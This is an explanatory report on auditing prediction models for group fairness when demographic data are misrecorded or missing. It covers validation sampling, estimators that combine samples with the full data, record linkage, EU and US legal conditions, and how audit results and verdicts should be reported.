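Here $N_s$ is the number of patients in stratum $s$, and $\sigma_s$ measures how much their influence on the final estimate varies. In the worked example, one more missed member of group 1 would lower the group's rate by 0.07 points, while one more flagged member would raise it by 0.03. Missed patients should therefore get more interviews than they would under proportional allocation. The allocation in the table above is close to the one this rule gives.

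The auditor can start with a guess, interview a first wave of people, and use their answers to plan the next wave. Shepherd, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of Error-prone Electronic Health Records with Multi-wave Validation Sampling*, planned their sample in waves like this to study whether weight gain in pregnancy was related to childhood obesity and asthma. They had the records of 10,335 mothers and their children at Vanderbilt. A research nurse checked 996 pairs of records in six waves, the first four designed for the obesity question and the last two for asthma.

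Sampling in waves helped the team recover from a coding error that put too many mothers with extreme weight changes in the first wave. The researchers found the error while planning the second wave, stopped sampling from nine strata that already had enough records, and moved the remaining effort to other strata. With a single wave, they would have used up the whole budget before noticing the error.

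When an audit covers several groups, the best validation sample for one may be poor for another. *Optimal two-phase sampling designs for generalized raking estimators with multiple parameters* (2025) studies how to design one sample for several estimates, and also favors sampling in waves because the design improves as validated data accumulate. *Optimal Multi-Wave Validation of Secondary Use Data with Outcome and Exposure Misclassification* (2021) covers data in which both the outcome and the exposure, the variable whose effect is under study, may be wrong. In a fairness audit, the demographic group would take the place of the exposure.

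The nurse in the Vanderbilt study compared the extracted data with the full medical record and found the wrong race in 5.4% of the checked records and the wrong ethnicity in 1.1%. The nurse did not ask the mothers, so if a clerk had guessed a mother's race and later notes repeated the guess, the nurse would have counted the guess as correct. Chart review is a reasonable way to validate a diagnosis, but an auditor who wants the self-identified group has to ask the patient.

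### Combining a small accurate sample with the full data

A validation sample on its own gives an unbiased but imprecise estimate, so several methods combine it with the full dataset, which gives a precise but possibly biased one. All of these methods gain precision because the recorded value, though sometimes wrong, is still informative.

Generalized raking does this by adjusting the weights. According to *Addressing errors in multiple variables using generalized raking and cumulative probability models* (2026), it changes them as little as possible while making the sample's weighted total of a known variable match the total in the full data. For instance, if the weighted sample contained too many patients recorded in group 1, raking would reduce their weights slightly.

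Raking helps only if the known variable is closely related to the one the analyst wants. In the Vanderbilt study, it cut the variance of the main obesity estimate by a third but did not reduce the variance of the asthma estimate. The extracted data almost always recorded obesity correctly, whereas the asthma diagnosis was correct for only 57% of the children who had one recorded. In the worked example above, raking to the totals for recorded group and prediction would change nothing, because the weights already match them.

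Kluger, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling*, study a method that is easier to follow. The auditor calculates the gap from the recorded groups in the unvalidated data, then adds a correction from the validation sample:

$$\hat g=\hat g^{*}_{\text{rest}}+\left(\hat g_{\text{sample}}-\hat g^{*}_{\text{sample}}\right).$$

The starred gaps use recorded groups, and the unstarred gap uses self-identified groups. Suppose the recorded gap is 7.4 points in the unvalidated data. In the sample, the gap is 8.0 points by recorded group and 10.5 by self-identified group. Misrecording has therefore reduced the gap by 2.5 points in the sample, and adding this to 7.4 gives a combined estimate of 9.9 points.

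The method allows errors to be related to the outcome or the prediction, because the auditor measures their effect directly in the sample. It requires that the auditor know each person's chance of selection, and that everyone had some chance of being selected and some chance of being left out. Non-response breaks the first condition because the auditor controls only who is asked, not who answers.

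Kluger and colleagues also multiply the two recorded gaps by a tuning factor, which shrinks toward zero if the recorded field is uninformative. In a large sample, the tuned estimate is therefore never less precise than the validation sample alone. For a simple random sample covering a share $v$ of the patients,

$$\frac{\text{variance with the full data}}{\text{variance with the sample alone}}=1-(1-v)\rho^2,$$

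where $\rho$ is the correlation between each person's influence on the two versions of the estimate. For a group's true positive rate, $\rho^2$ is roughly the sensitivity of the recorded group times its predictive value, provided that errors are unrelated to the prediction.

In the worked example, $\rho^2$ is about 0.56. Adding the full data to a simple random sample of 1,000 would cut the variance by 54% and reduce the margin of error from about 13 points to 9. But the Florida hospital records had a sensitivity of 28% and a predictive value of 25% for American Indian and Alaska Native mothers. With those records, $\rho^2$ would be about 0.07 and the gain would be negligible. Groups with the worst records need the largest validation samples because these methods help them least.

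*Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* addresses a different problem, in which every patient's group is known but few patients have a confirmed outcome. Its method, Infairness, uses the confirmed outcomes in each group to learn how the outcome relates to the model's risk score and other data, then fills in the missing outcomes. In the audit of a depression model, experts had confirmed the diagnosis for 872 patients but not for another 28,766. Infairness reduced the variance of the estimated gaps in true and false positive rates by at least 43.5%, so it would need at least 43.5% fewer confirmed outcomes for the same precision.

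Infairness does not correct misrecorded groups. An auditor who used it with those in the worked example would get a narrower interval around 7.4 points, when the real gap is 10.

In one of the paper's simulated scenarios with 400 confirmed cases, an older method that relies on a specific statistical model produced 95% intervals that contained the true gap only about 70% of the time. With 1,000 confirmed cases, the figure fell below 40%, because the intervals narrowed around the wrong value.

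| Method | Corrects wrong groups | Handles missing or wrong outcomes | How the auditor must draw the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted validation sample | Yes | Yes, if the auditor checks outcomes too | With known chances of selection |
| Generalized raking | Yes | Yes, if the auditor checks outcomes too | With known chances of selection |
| Infairness | No | Missing outcomes only | At random, overall or within each group |
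| Method of Kluger and colleagues | Yes | Yes, if the auditor checks outcomes too | With known chances of selection |

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from studies other than fairness audits with misrecorded groups. Shepherd and colleagues studied health outcomes, and one of Kluger and colleagues' demonstrations related house prices to road density and nighttime lighting, both estimated from satellite images. The mathematics should also apply to a model's error rates, but a hospital that tried these methods on them would be among the first.

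### Linking to a better source

Linkage can provide a better demographic value for most patients without asking them for it. *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information* reports that the Census Bureau found a match in its reference file for 97.7% of eligible primary care patients, and that 93.9% of those had a usable race or ethnicity in census or survey data. Linkage therefore covered about 92% of eligible patients, far more than a survey would be likely to reach. An earlier check on a subset of the patients found no substantial differences in match rates by recorded race or ethnicity.

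The patients without a usable value may still be unusual. They could include people who recently moved to the country or whom the census missed. An auditor could treat them as a separate stratum and survey a sample of them, which would combine the strengths of record linkage and a validation sample.

Access to census data is the main obstacle. The researchers worked inside the Census Bureau's secure computer system, after the bureau replaced names, addresses and Social Security numbers with anonymous keys. They first accessed the data in September 2023 and published in March 2026. The law also allows only statistical uses, so a hospital could not copy census answers into its patients' records.

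| Source | Who is in it | Quality of the group data | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census and its surveys | Most residents | Usually good, but one person may answer for the household | Approved projects inside the bureau's secure system |
| Birth certificates | Mothers and children | The mother's own report | Agreement with the state |
| Disease registries | People with the disease | Better on average than health records | Agreement with the registry |
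| Insurance records | Members of the plan | Often blank or copied from older sources | Agreement with the insurer or public program |

The rating for disease registries comes from a study cited in *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems*, which found that race and ethnicity were less complete and less accurate in health records than in registries. A cancer registry would be a good reference for auditing a model that predicts survival after a cancer diagnosis, but much less useful for one that predicts who will get cancer, because it leaves out people who never had cancer.

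Insurance records are usually the easiest to obtain, since hospitals already exchange data with insurers, but they may be no better than the hospital's own.

Another proposal is for an independent organization to hold people's sensitive data and run audits for others. Ramineni and colleagues note that such data is still hard to access in practice.

### Better data at registration

Validation samples and linkage repair an audit after staff have already made the errors. A hospital can also reduce the errors in future records. Tsalidis and colleagues recommend several changes:

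- Let patients enter their own race and ethnicity before the visit, and follow up with those who don't.
- Explain why the hospital wants the information.
- Train everyone who collects or handles the data, and give staff a script.
- Use online forms that suggest options as the patient types, which makes a long list easier to use.

These recommendations are sensible, but they do not come from trials, and the evidence that they work is limited. Tsalidis and colleagues know of no public training program that a hospital could adopt as is.

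*Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems* describes earlier research that compared places with a standard policy for recording race and ethnicity to places with lax standards, where clerks judged by appearance or asked in their own way. Records from the places with lax standards undercounted some groups, overcounted others and used "other" too often. This supports using standard questions, although the places may have differed in other ways too.

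Having patients enter their own data can at least show how bad the existing records are. Tsalidis and colleagues cite a New York City health system that had no recorded race or ethnicity for 57.9% of its 2.5 million patients. Among patients who entered their own, 66.5% chose categories that differed from their record. Some of those differences may reflect more detailed options on the new form rather than staff mistakes.

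A hospital could test a new form or training program with two small validation samples, one taken before the change and one after. Suppose the records correctly identify 71% of Black patients, as in one of the Michigan health systems, and the hospital hopes to reach 85%. It would need answers from about 140 Black patients in each sample to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Introducing the change at clinics in a random order would help separate its effect from the effects of other changes at the hospital.

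Better registration does little to correct the records of patients who never return, and an audit of last year's predictions would still use those uncorrected records. The hospital should also keep the old entries, because the new form could create a false gap in the audit if patients the model flagged return more often and have their records corrected first.

### Legal conditions in the European Union

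European data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include racial or ethnic origin and health, but not a person's sex. The EU AI Act originally made an exception for companies that develop high-risk AI systems and need such data to detect and correct bias. A set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI extended the exception to organizations that use high-risk systems, potentially including hospitals, and to the developers and users of other AI systems. IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* dates the change to July 27, 2026.

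The conditions are still strict. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new Article 4a allows this use only on an exceptional basis. DLA Piper explains that developers of high-risk systems may process the data only as far as strictly necessary, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not suffice. Europe's data protection authorities had recommended strict necessity, a clearly defined scope and strong safeguards in January 2026, as National Law Review reported.

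A two-phase design fits these conditions well because an auditor who asks 1,000 patients can more easily show that the data are strictly necessary than one who asks all 20,000. The sample-size calculation is part of the justification. The auditor should also write down why the recorded field, a proxy or synthetic data would not be enough. A hospital that asks patients directly may not need the exception, because explicit consent is a separate legal basis under EU data protection law.

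According to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), EU data protection law still applies to personal data processed under the AI Act, with Article 4a as one of the exceptions. The Act does not cover AI systems that exist solely for scientific research.

Tsalidis and colleagues point out that the Act also requires the data behind high-risk systems to be as representative, complete and free of errors as possible. Many of the duties for high-risk systems have been postponed to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Under the conditions above, a developer can therefore already use sensitive data to look for bias before the main duties take effect.

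### Legal conditions in the United States

The main US health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), does not stop a hospital from asking patients about race, ethnicity or gender. The hospital can generally use the answers to assess and improve its own care without each patient's written permission. If an outside company runs the audit, it must sign a contract to protect the data, and the hospital should share only what the audit requires.

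If an audit's main purpose is to produce generalizable knowledge, it counts as research and different rules apply. The hospital then usually needs each patient's written permission or a waiver from a review board, although it can share data without direct identifiers under a data use agreement. An auditor who may want to publish should settle whether the audit is research before contacting anyone.

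HIPAA does not always require consent for linkage either. The researchers in the census study did not ask individual patients for consent, because they analyzed anonymized records and federal law authorizes the bureau to link data. They considered the secure transfer to the bureau enough to meet the data owner's HIPAA obligations. A hospital can't assume the same reasoning would cover a link to a private company's data, because the company would lack the Census Bureau's legal authority.

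### Which design fixes which fault

| Design | Fault it addresses | Main cost | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-phase survey | Wrong and blank fields | About 1,000 interviews in the worked example | Non-response, and people with no record |
| Survey in several waves | The same, with fewer wasted interviews | More time and planning | The same |
| Combining the sample with full data | Wide intervals from a small sample | Statistical work | Little gain where the recorded field is poor |
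| Infairness | Too few confirmed outcomes | Expert review of several hundred records | Wrong or blank groups |
| Census linkage | Wrong and blank fields for most patients | Years of work and restricted access | Unmatched patients, and answers given by someone else |
| Birth certificate or registry linkage | Wrong and blank fields for some patients | An agreement and a linkage project | Everyone outside the source |
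| Better registration | Future wrong, blank and late values | Staff training and new forms | Past records, and patients who never come in |

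## Reporting an audit built on imperfect demographic data

A validation sample or a link to better records reduces the error in demographic data but rarely removes it, so an audit report has to show how much remains. It should give enough counts for a reader to recalculate the gap under different assumptions. Few published evaluations provide nearly this much detail. Rountree and colleagues note that researchers commonly report a fairness metric as a single number, without even an interval for sampling error.

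### What to include

A reader needs the following for each comparison:

1. Who filled in the demographic field, whether they asked the patient, which options the form offered, and how the auditor turned the answers into groups.
2. The share of blank fields at each site, with separate counts for flagged and missed patients.
3. The estimated error rates for each group, and how the auditor measured them.
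4. The dates of the predictions and of the data extract, and the version of the model.
5. Every exclusion, with the size of each group before and after it.
6. The uncorrected gap and the corrected gap, side by side.
7. A range for the corrected gap that covers data error as well as sampling error.

Readers need to know how many patients with blanks the model flagged and how many it missed, not just the total. In the earlier example with 5,000 patients, a reader who knew only that there were 200 blanks would have to allow for a gap of anywhere from 0 to 20 points. Knowing that the model flagged 120 of those patients and missed 80 narrows the range to between 0.2 and 12.4 points.

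The uncorrected gap belongs in the report alongside the corrected one because every correction relies on assumptions. Reporting both lets a reader who doubts those assumptions see how much they changed the result.

An audit's date matters because organizations replace old audits. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected 116 published audits of hiring tools and noticed that new audits often overwrote the old ones at the same web address. Without a version number, they also could not tell whether a result had changed because the tool had changed.

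### A model entry

The table shows how a hospital might report the worked example, in which 20,000 patients have the outcome. It uses the validation sample of 1,000 interviews and assumes the field has no blanks.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Metric | True positive rate in group 0 minus the rate in group 1 |
| Source of the groups | Registration staff asked patients and chose from a list |
| Dates | Data extracted 16 months after the predictions |
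| Blank fields | None at any site |
| Accuracy of the field | Records list about 72% of group 1's members correctly, among both flagged and missed patients. About 75% of the people recorded in group 1 belong there. |
| Exclusions | Patients admitted only to other hospitals, number unknown |
| Uncorrected gap | 7.4 points (4.5 to 10.3, sampling error only) |
| Corrected gap | 10.3 points (3 to 18, sampling error and error in the recorded groups) |
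| Largest acceptable gap | 5 points, fixed before the audit |
| Verdict | Gap found |

The corrected range is about two and a half times as wide as the uncorrected one. The uncorrected range is narrower only because it is calculated as if every recorded group were correct, but a hospital may be tempted to publish it because it looks more precise.

Even the wider range leaves out some errors. It does not cover patients admitted elsewhere, and it is valid only if the people who answered the interviewers were like those who did not. The report should state these limits next to the range and, where possible, estimate how much they could matter.

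### Three verdicts

An auditor should decide on the largest acceptable gap before seeing any results, as Anterior did. The auditor can then reach a verdict by comparing that limit with the range for the corrected gap.

| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| Gap found | The range excludes zero and extends beyond the largest acceptable gap |
| Gap ruled out | The whole range is within the largest acceptable gap, in both directions |
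| Inconclusive | The range includes zero and also extends beyond the largest acceptable gap |

Every possible range fits exactly one of these. "Gap ruled out" means only that any gap is small enough to accept. If the limit is 5 points, a very large audit could estimate a gap of 1 to 2 points, and that gap would count as ruled out even though it is almost certainly real.

"Gap found" does not prove that the gap exceeds the limit. The range in the model entry starts at 3 points, so the real gap could be slightly below the 5-point limit. A stricter rule would require the whole range to be above the limit, but a hospital could then avoid acting on a probable 10-point gap because its audit was small.

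How an auditor handles blanks can change the verdict. In the example with 5,000 patients, dropping the blanks gives a gap of 5.0 points with an interval from about 1.8 to 8.2, so the verdict would be "gap found". If the auditor makes no assumption about the blanks, the range must run from the lower confidence limit of the smallest possible gap to the upper limit of the largest, which is about −3 to 16 points, and the result is inconclusive. The 80 interviews described earlier would narrow the range to about 3 to 10 points, and the verdict would again be "gap found", without an untested assumption about who has a blank field.

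An inconclusive verdict should come with an estimate of what would settle the question, because otherwise it can easily be used to end the inquiry. Suppose two groups have equal true positive rates of 80%, and group 0 is much larger than group 1. With perfect records, the auditor would need about 670 members of group 1 with the outcome to have an 80% chance of ruling out a 5-point gap. If errors in the records multiply gaps by 0.741, as in the worked example, the auditor would need about 1,200 people with the outcome who are recorded as group 1. UC Davis had 25 American Indian or Alaska Native patients with the outcome, so a second year of data would not have been nearly enough for that group.

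### Why "not significant" does not mean equal

A difference is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one that large. A non-significant difference can mean that the groups are equal, or that the audit was too small to detect a difference between them.

In *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* (2026), Alu, Oluwadare and colleagues created 1,000 artificial patients, made men less likely than women to be readmitted to the hospital, and trained two models to predict readmission. In a test on 300 patients, one of the models, a random forest, identified 61% of the readmitted women and 53% of the readmitted men. The paper gives this gap as 7.5 percentage points in one table and 5.5 in another, reports a p-value of 0.57, and describes the result as consistent with chance.

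It is also consistent with a large gap. When the researchers repeated the test on five different parts of the data, the average gap was 13.3 points, with an interval from −3.9 to 30.6. Under the rule above, this is inconclusive. The paper sensibly suggests continued monitoring in such cases, but it also presents the result as evidence that the audit can distinguish systematic discrimination from random variation. One non-significant result can't show that, especially since gender did affect the outcome in these data.

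Errors in the demographic field make this mistake more likely, because they usually shrink the measured gap. In the earlier example where group 1 was only 1% of the patients with the outcome, a real gap of 10 points appeared as 3.7. The uncorrected interval around 3.7 runs from −0.6 to 8.0, so the difference is not statistically significant. A hospital that accepted gaps of up to 9 points would also wrongly conclude that it had ruled out a larger one. The corrected interval runs from −1.6 to 21.6, which correctly makes the result inconclusive. The auditor therefore has to apply the rule to the corrected interval.

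### Tomar's test of hidden group labels

Many audits also recommend a mitigation, a way to make the model fairer. In the census data study mentioned earlier, first posted in June 2025 and since revised, Tomar tested how much missing demographic data changes that recommendation.

The study had four prediction tasks, including income and employment. Tomar divided the data for each task in 28 ways, by year or by state, and ran each version with five random seeds, for a total of 560 audits. Each audit compared ordinary training with four mitigations to find which worked best under each of four criteria, such as the smallest gap in error rates. Tomar then hid some or all of the race and sex labels, either at random or mostly from people outside one majority group, and checked whether the best method changed.

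| What changed | Audits with a different recommendation |
|---|---|
| Labels hidden, average of all ten settings | 37.3% |
| 20% of labels hidden at random | 20.1% |
| 90% of labels hidden at random | 42.2% |
| About 90% of labels hidden, mostly outside the majority group | 44.6% |
| All labels hidden | 60.2% |
| No labels hidden, but a different seed | 53.8% |

Rerunning a complete audit with another seed changed the recommendation more often than hiding labels did, except when all the labels were hidden. That exception came from how the audit broke ties. Without any labels, two of the mitigations produced exactly the same model as ordinary training, and the audit chose among the three alphabetically. When Tomar counted identical models as one, the rate of changed recommendations with no labels fell from 60.2% to 43.7%.

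The result is useful mainly as a warning about unstable recommendations. If an audit would often recommend something else after a rerun, a hospital should not put much weight on which mitigation ranked first. But the comparison with reruns is somewhat uneven, as Tomar acknowledges, because each new seed also changed which people were in the data, while hiding labels did not. A rerun on the same people would probably change fewer recommendations, and some of the settings with hidden labels might then be worse than a rerun.

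More importantly, Tomar hid labels only during training and mitigation, and used all of them to measure the gaps. An auditor with blank fields can't do that, so the study does not show that measured gaps stay accurate when labels are missing. It also did not test the effect of wrong labels, since it treated every remaining label as correct.

### Nine fields for an audit report

From these results, Tomar derives a list of nine things that an audit report should disclose.

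| Field | What the report should give |
|---|---|
| 1. Candidate set | Every mitigation the audit could have recommended |
| 2. Criterion and margin | The rule for choosing among them, including how much accuracy it allows them to lose and how it breaks ties |
| 3. Equivalence class | Which candidates made identical predictions |
| 4. Seed floor | How often the result changes when the audit runs again with complete labels |
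| 5. Realized availability | The share of people whose group is known, and the number unknown |
| 6. Missingness mechanism | Whether labels are missing at random or more often for some groups |
| 7. Intersectional gaps | Gaps between combined groups, such as Black women and white men |
| 8. Worst-group accuracy | The accuracy for the worst-off group next to the accuracy for everyone |
| 9. Worst-cell identity | Which group is worst off, and how often that changes |

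The ninth field shows why a number needs a baseline. When a mitigation that sets a separate threshold for each group lowered the worst-off group's accuracy, a different group had become the worst-off 73.4% of the time. Tomar also compared ordinary models that differed only in their random seed, and the worst-off group changed 58.4% of the time. Only the remaining 15 percentage points of the apparent shift in harm between groups can be attributed to the mitigation.

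The list is a good start for an audit that chooses between mitigations, and most of it is easy to provide, but it has two weaknesses for a hospital with faulty records. None of the nine fields covers how often the recorded group is wrong, so a report could complete them all and still use a group like the recorded Pacific Islanders in the primary care linkage study, most of whom the census listed in other groups. The sixth field is also much easier to fill in for a simulation than for a hospital. Tomar knew why the labels were missing, but an auditor with only the incomplete records can't fully determine this and should report it as an assumption.

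### Whether a bad audit would pass

Existing rules and guidelines require much less. The table compares four of them.

| Rule or guideline | Status | What it requires on group data | Would an audit with badly recorded groups pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | In force | A count of people whose group is unknown | Yes |
| US health rule on decision tools, section 92.210 | In force | Nothing specific | It does not require an audit |
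| Colorado's testing rule for life insurers | 2023 draft | Race estimated from names and addresses | Often |
| STANDING Together | Voluntary | A description of the categories and of missing data | Yes, if the documentation is honest about the problem |

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 covers automated tools that screen people for jobs and promotions. An employer may use one only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. *The Rules of the City of New York* requires the auditor to calculate the positive prediction rate by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, then divide each group's rate by the highest rate to get an impact ratio. The employer must publish the results along with the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. The auditor can leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than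 2% of the data, but must justify this and still publish the category's size and rate.

*Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, adds that auditors may not infer anyone's race or sex. It sets no standard for statistical significance and requires no particular action if the results look bad.

An example in the rules shows how little readers can learn from the number of unknowns alone. A tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 white applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.84, which is above the 0.8 threshold of the 80% rule. The tool also assessed 250 people of unknown sex or race, but the rules do not require the employer to state how many of them it selected. If 22 of the 250 were Black applicants whom the tool rejected, and the rate for white applicants stayed the same, the ratio would fall below 0.8.

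The example also contains an error that an auditor could catch by adding up the groups. One table lists 408 Hispanic applicants, 204 of them selected by the tool, while the table that splits them by sex lists 395, with 172 selected. Applicants of unknown sex can't explain the difference, because the first table has 32 more selections but only 13 more people. The impact ratio for Hispanic applicants is 0.97 with the first set of figures and 0.84 with the second.

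Real audits have much bigger gaps in their data. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of the 116 audits lacked race or sex for some applicants, and several lacked it for more than half. Where an audit disclosed the number of unknowns, they calculated how low each impact ratio could go. 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8 if all the unknown applicants belonged to the group in question, and 28% could if the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones. Both calculations hold the other groups' rates fixed, so the figures are illustrations, not exact bounds. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even though demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants.

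An employer with too little data of its own can use test data, which do not come from actual use of the tool. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires the published summary to explain why test data were used and how they were obtained, but the city has set no standards for such data. Gerchick and colleagues found an audit that used applicant scores produced by a random number generator. Such an audit has no missing demographic data, but it cannot show how the tool treats real applicants.

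The law does not require anyone to check whether the recorded groups are correct, so an audit with badly recorded groups would pass. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, citing inaccurate compliance reviews among other problems. The law was still in effect in August 2026, when Cunningham and Witt (2026) described the gaps in enforcement as significant.

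### The US health rule

Section 92.210 generally prohibits discrimination through patient care decision support tools, in addition to setting out the duties described earlier for tools that use race, sex or similar attributes as inputs. If a model uses none of those attributes, the general prohibition still applies to it, but the duty to look for risks does not, even if the model performs much worse for one group. The section does not mention audits, metrics or the quality of demographic data.

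The section is still in force, according to the Federal Register, but another change has weakened the legal reasons to measure gaps. In July 2026, HHS ended disparate-impact liability under its regulations for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. This liability had applied to practices that harm one group more than another, even without intent to discriminate. HHS will still consider statistical disparities, along with other evidence, when it investigates intentional discrimination.

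Section 92.210 belongs to a separate rule under the Affordable Care Act, and the HHS announcement does not mention it, so it is uncertain how far a hospital could be liable under that section for an unintended gap. A hospital that documents its audits, including the error rates of its demographic fields, would at least have evidence of reasonable efforts.

### Colorado's draft and the STANDING Together recommendations

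Colorado passed a law in 2021 against unfair discrimination in insurers' use of algorithms and outside consumer data. In September 2023, the state's Division of Insurance published a draft rule on how life insurers should test for it. Insurers would estimate each applicant's race with BIFSG and compare approval rates for Black, Hispanic, and Asian and Pacific Islander applicants with the rate for white applicants. New York City prohibits this kind of inference. Insurers would have to investigate further only if a difference was statistically significant and at least 5 percentage points. The final rule could differ.

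One advantage of the draft is that insurers could still run the test when race fields are blank. But its two conditions treat a non-significant difference as a pass and ignore errors in the estimates. If errors unrelated to approval shrank the gap by the factor in the worked example, a real gap of 6 points would appear as 4.4, and the insurer would not have to investigate further. Errors could also exaggerate a gap, as they did in the study of car insurance prices, and lead an insurer to investigate a difference that was really below 5 points.

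STANDING Together, an international project on bias in health data, published 29 recommendations in December 2024. It recommends that people who compile a health dataset document how it classifies patients and where information about them is missing, and that developers who use the dataset identify the groups at risk of harm and evaluate their model's performance for those groups. These recommendations come closest of the four to the list at the start of this section.

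However, they are voluntary and set no minimum accuracy for demographic fields. A hospital could comply even if its records misclassified most of a small group, as long as it disclosed the problem. Omitting a minimum is defensible in a documentation standard, because a strict one might lead hospitals to leave out small groups. But readers still need the error rates and the corrected range to judge whether a reported gap is real.
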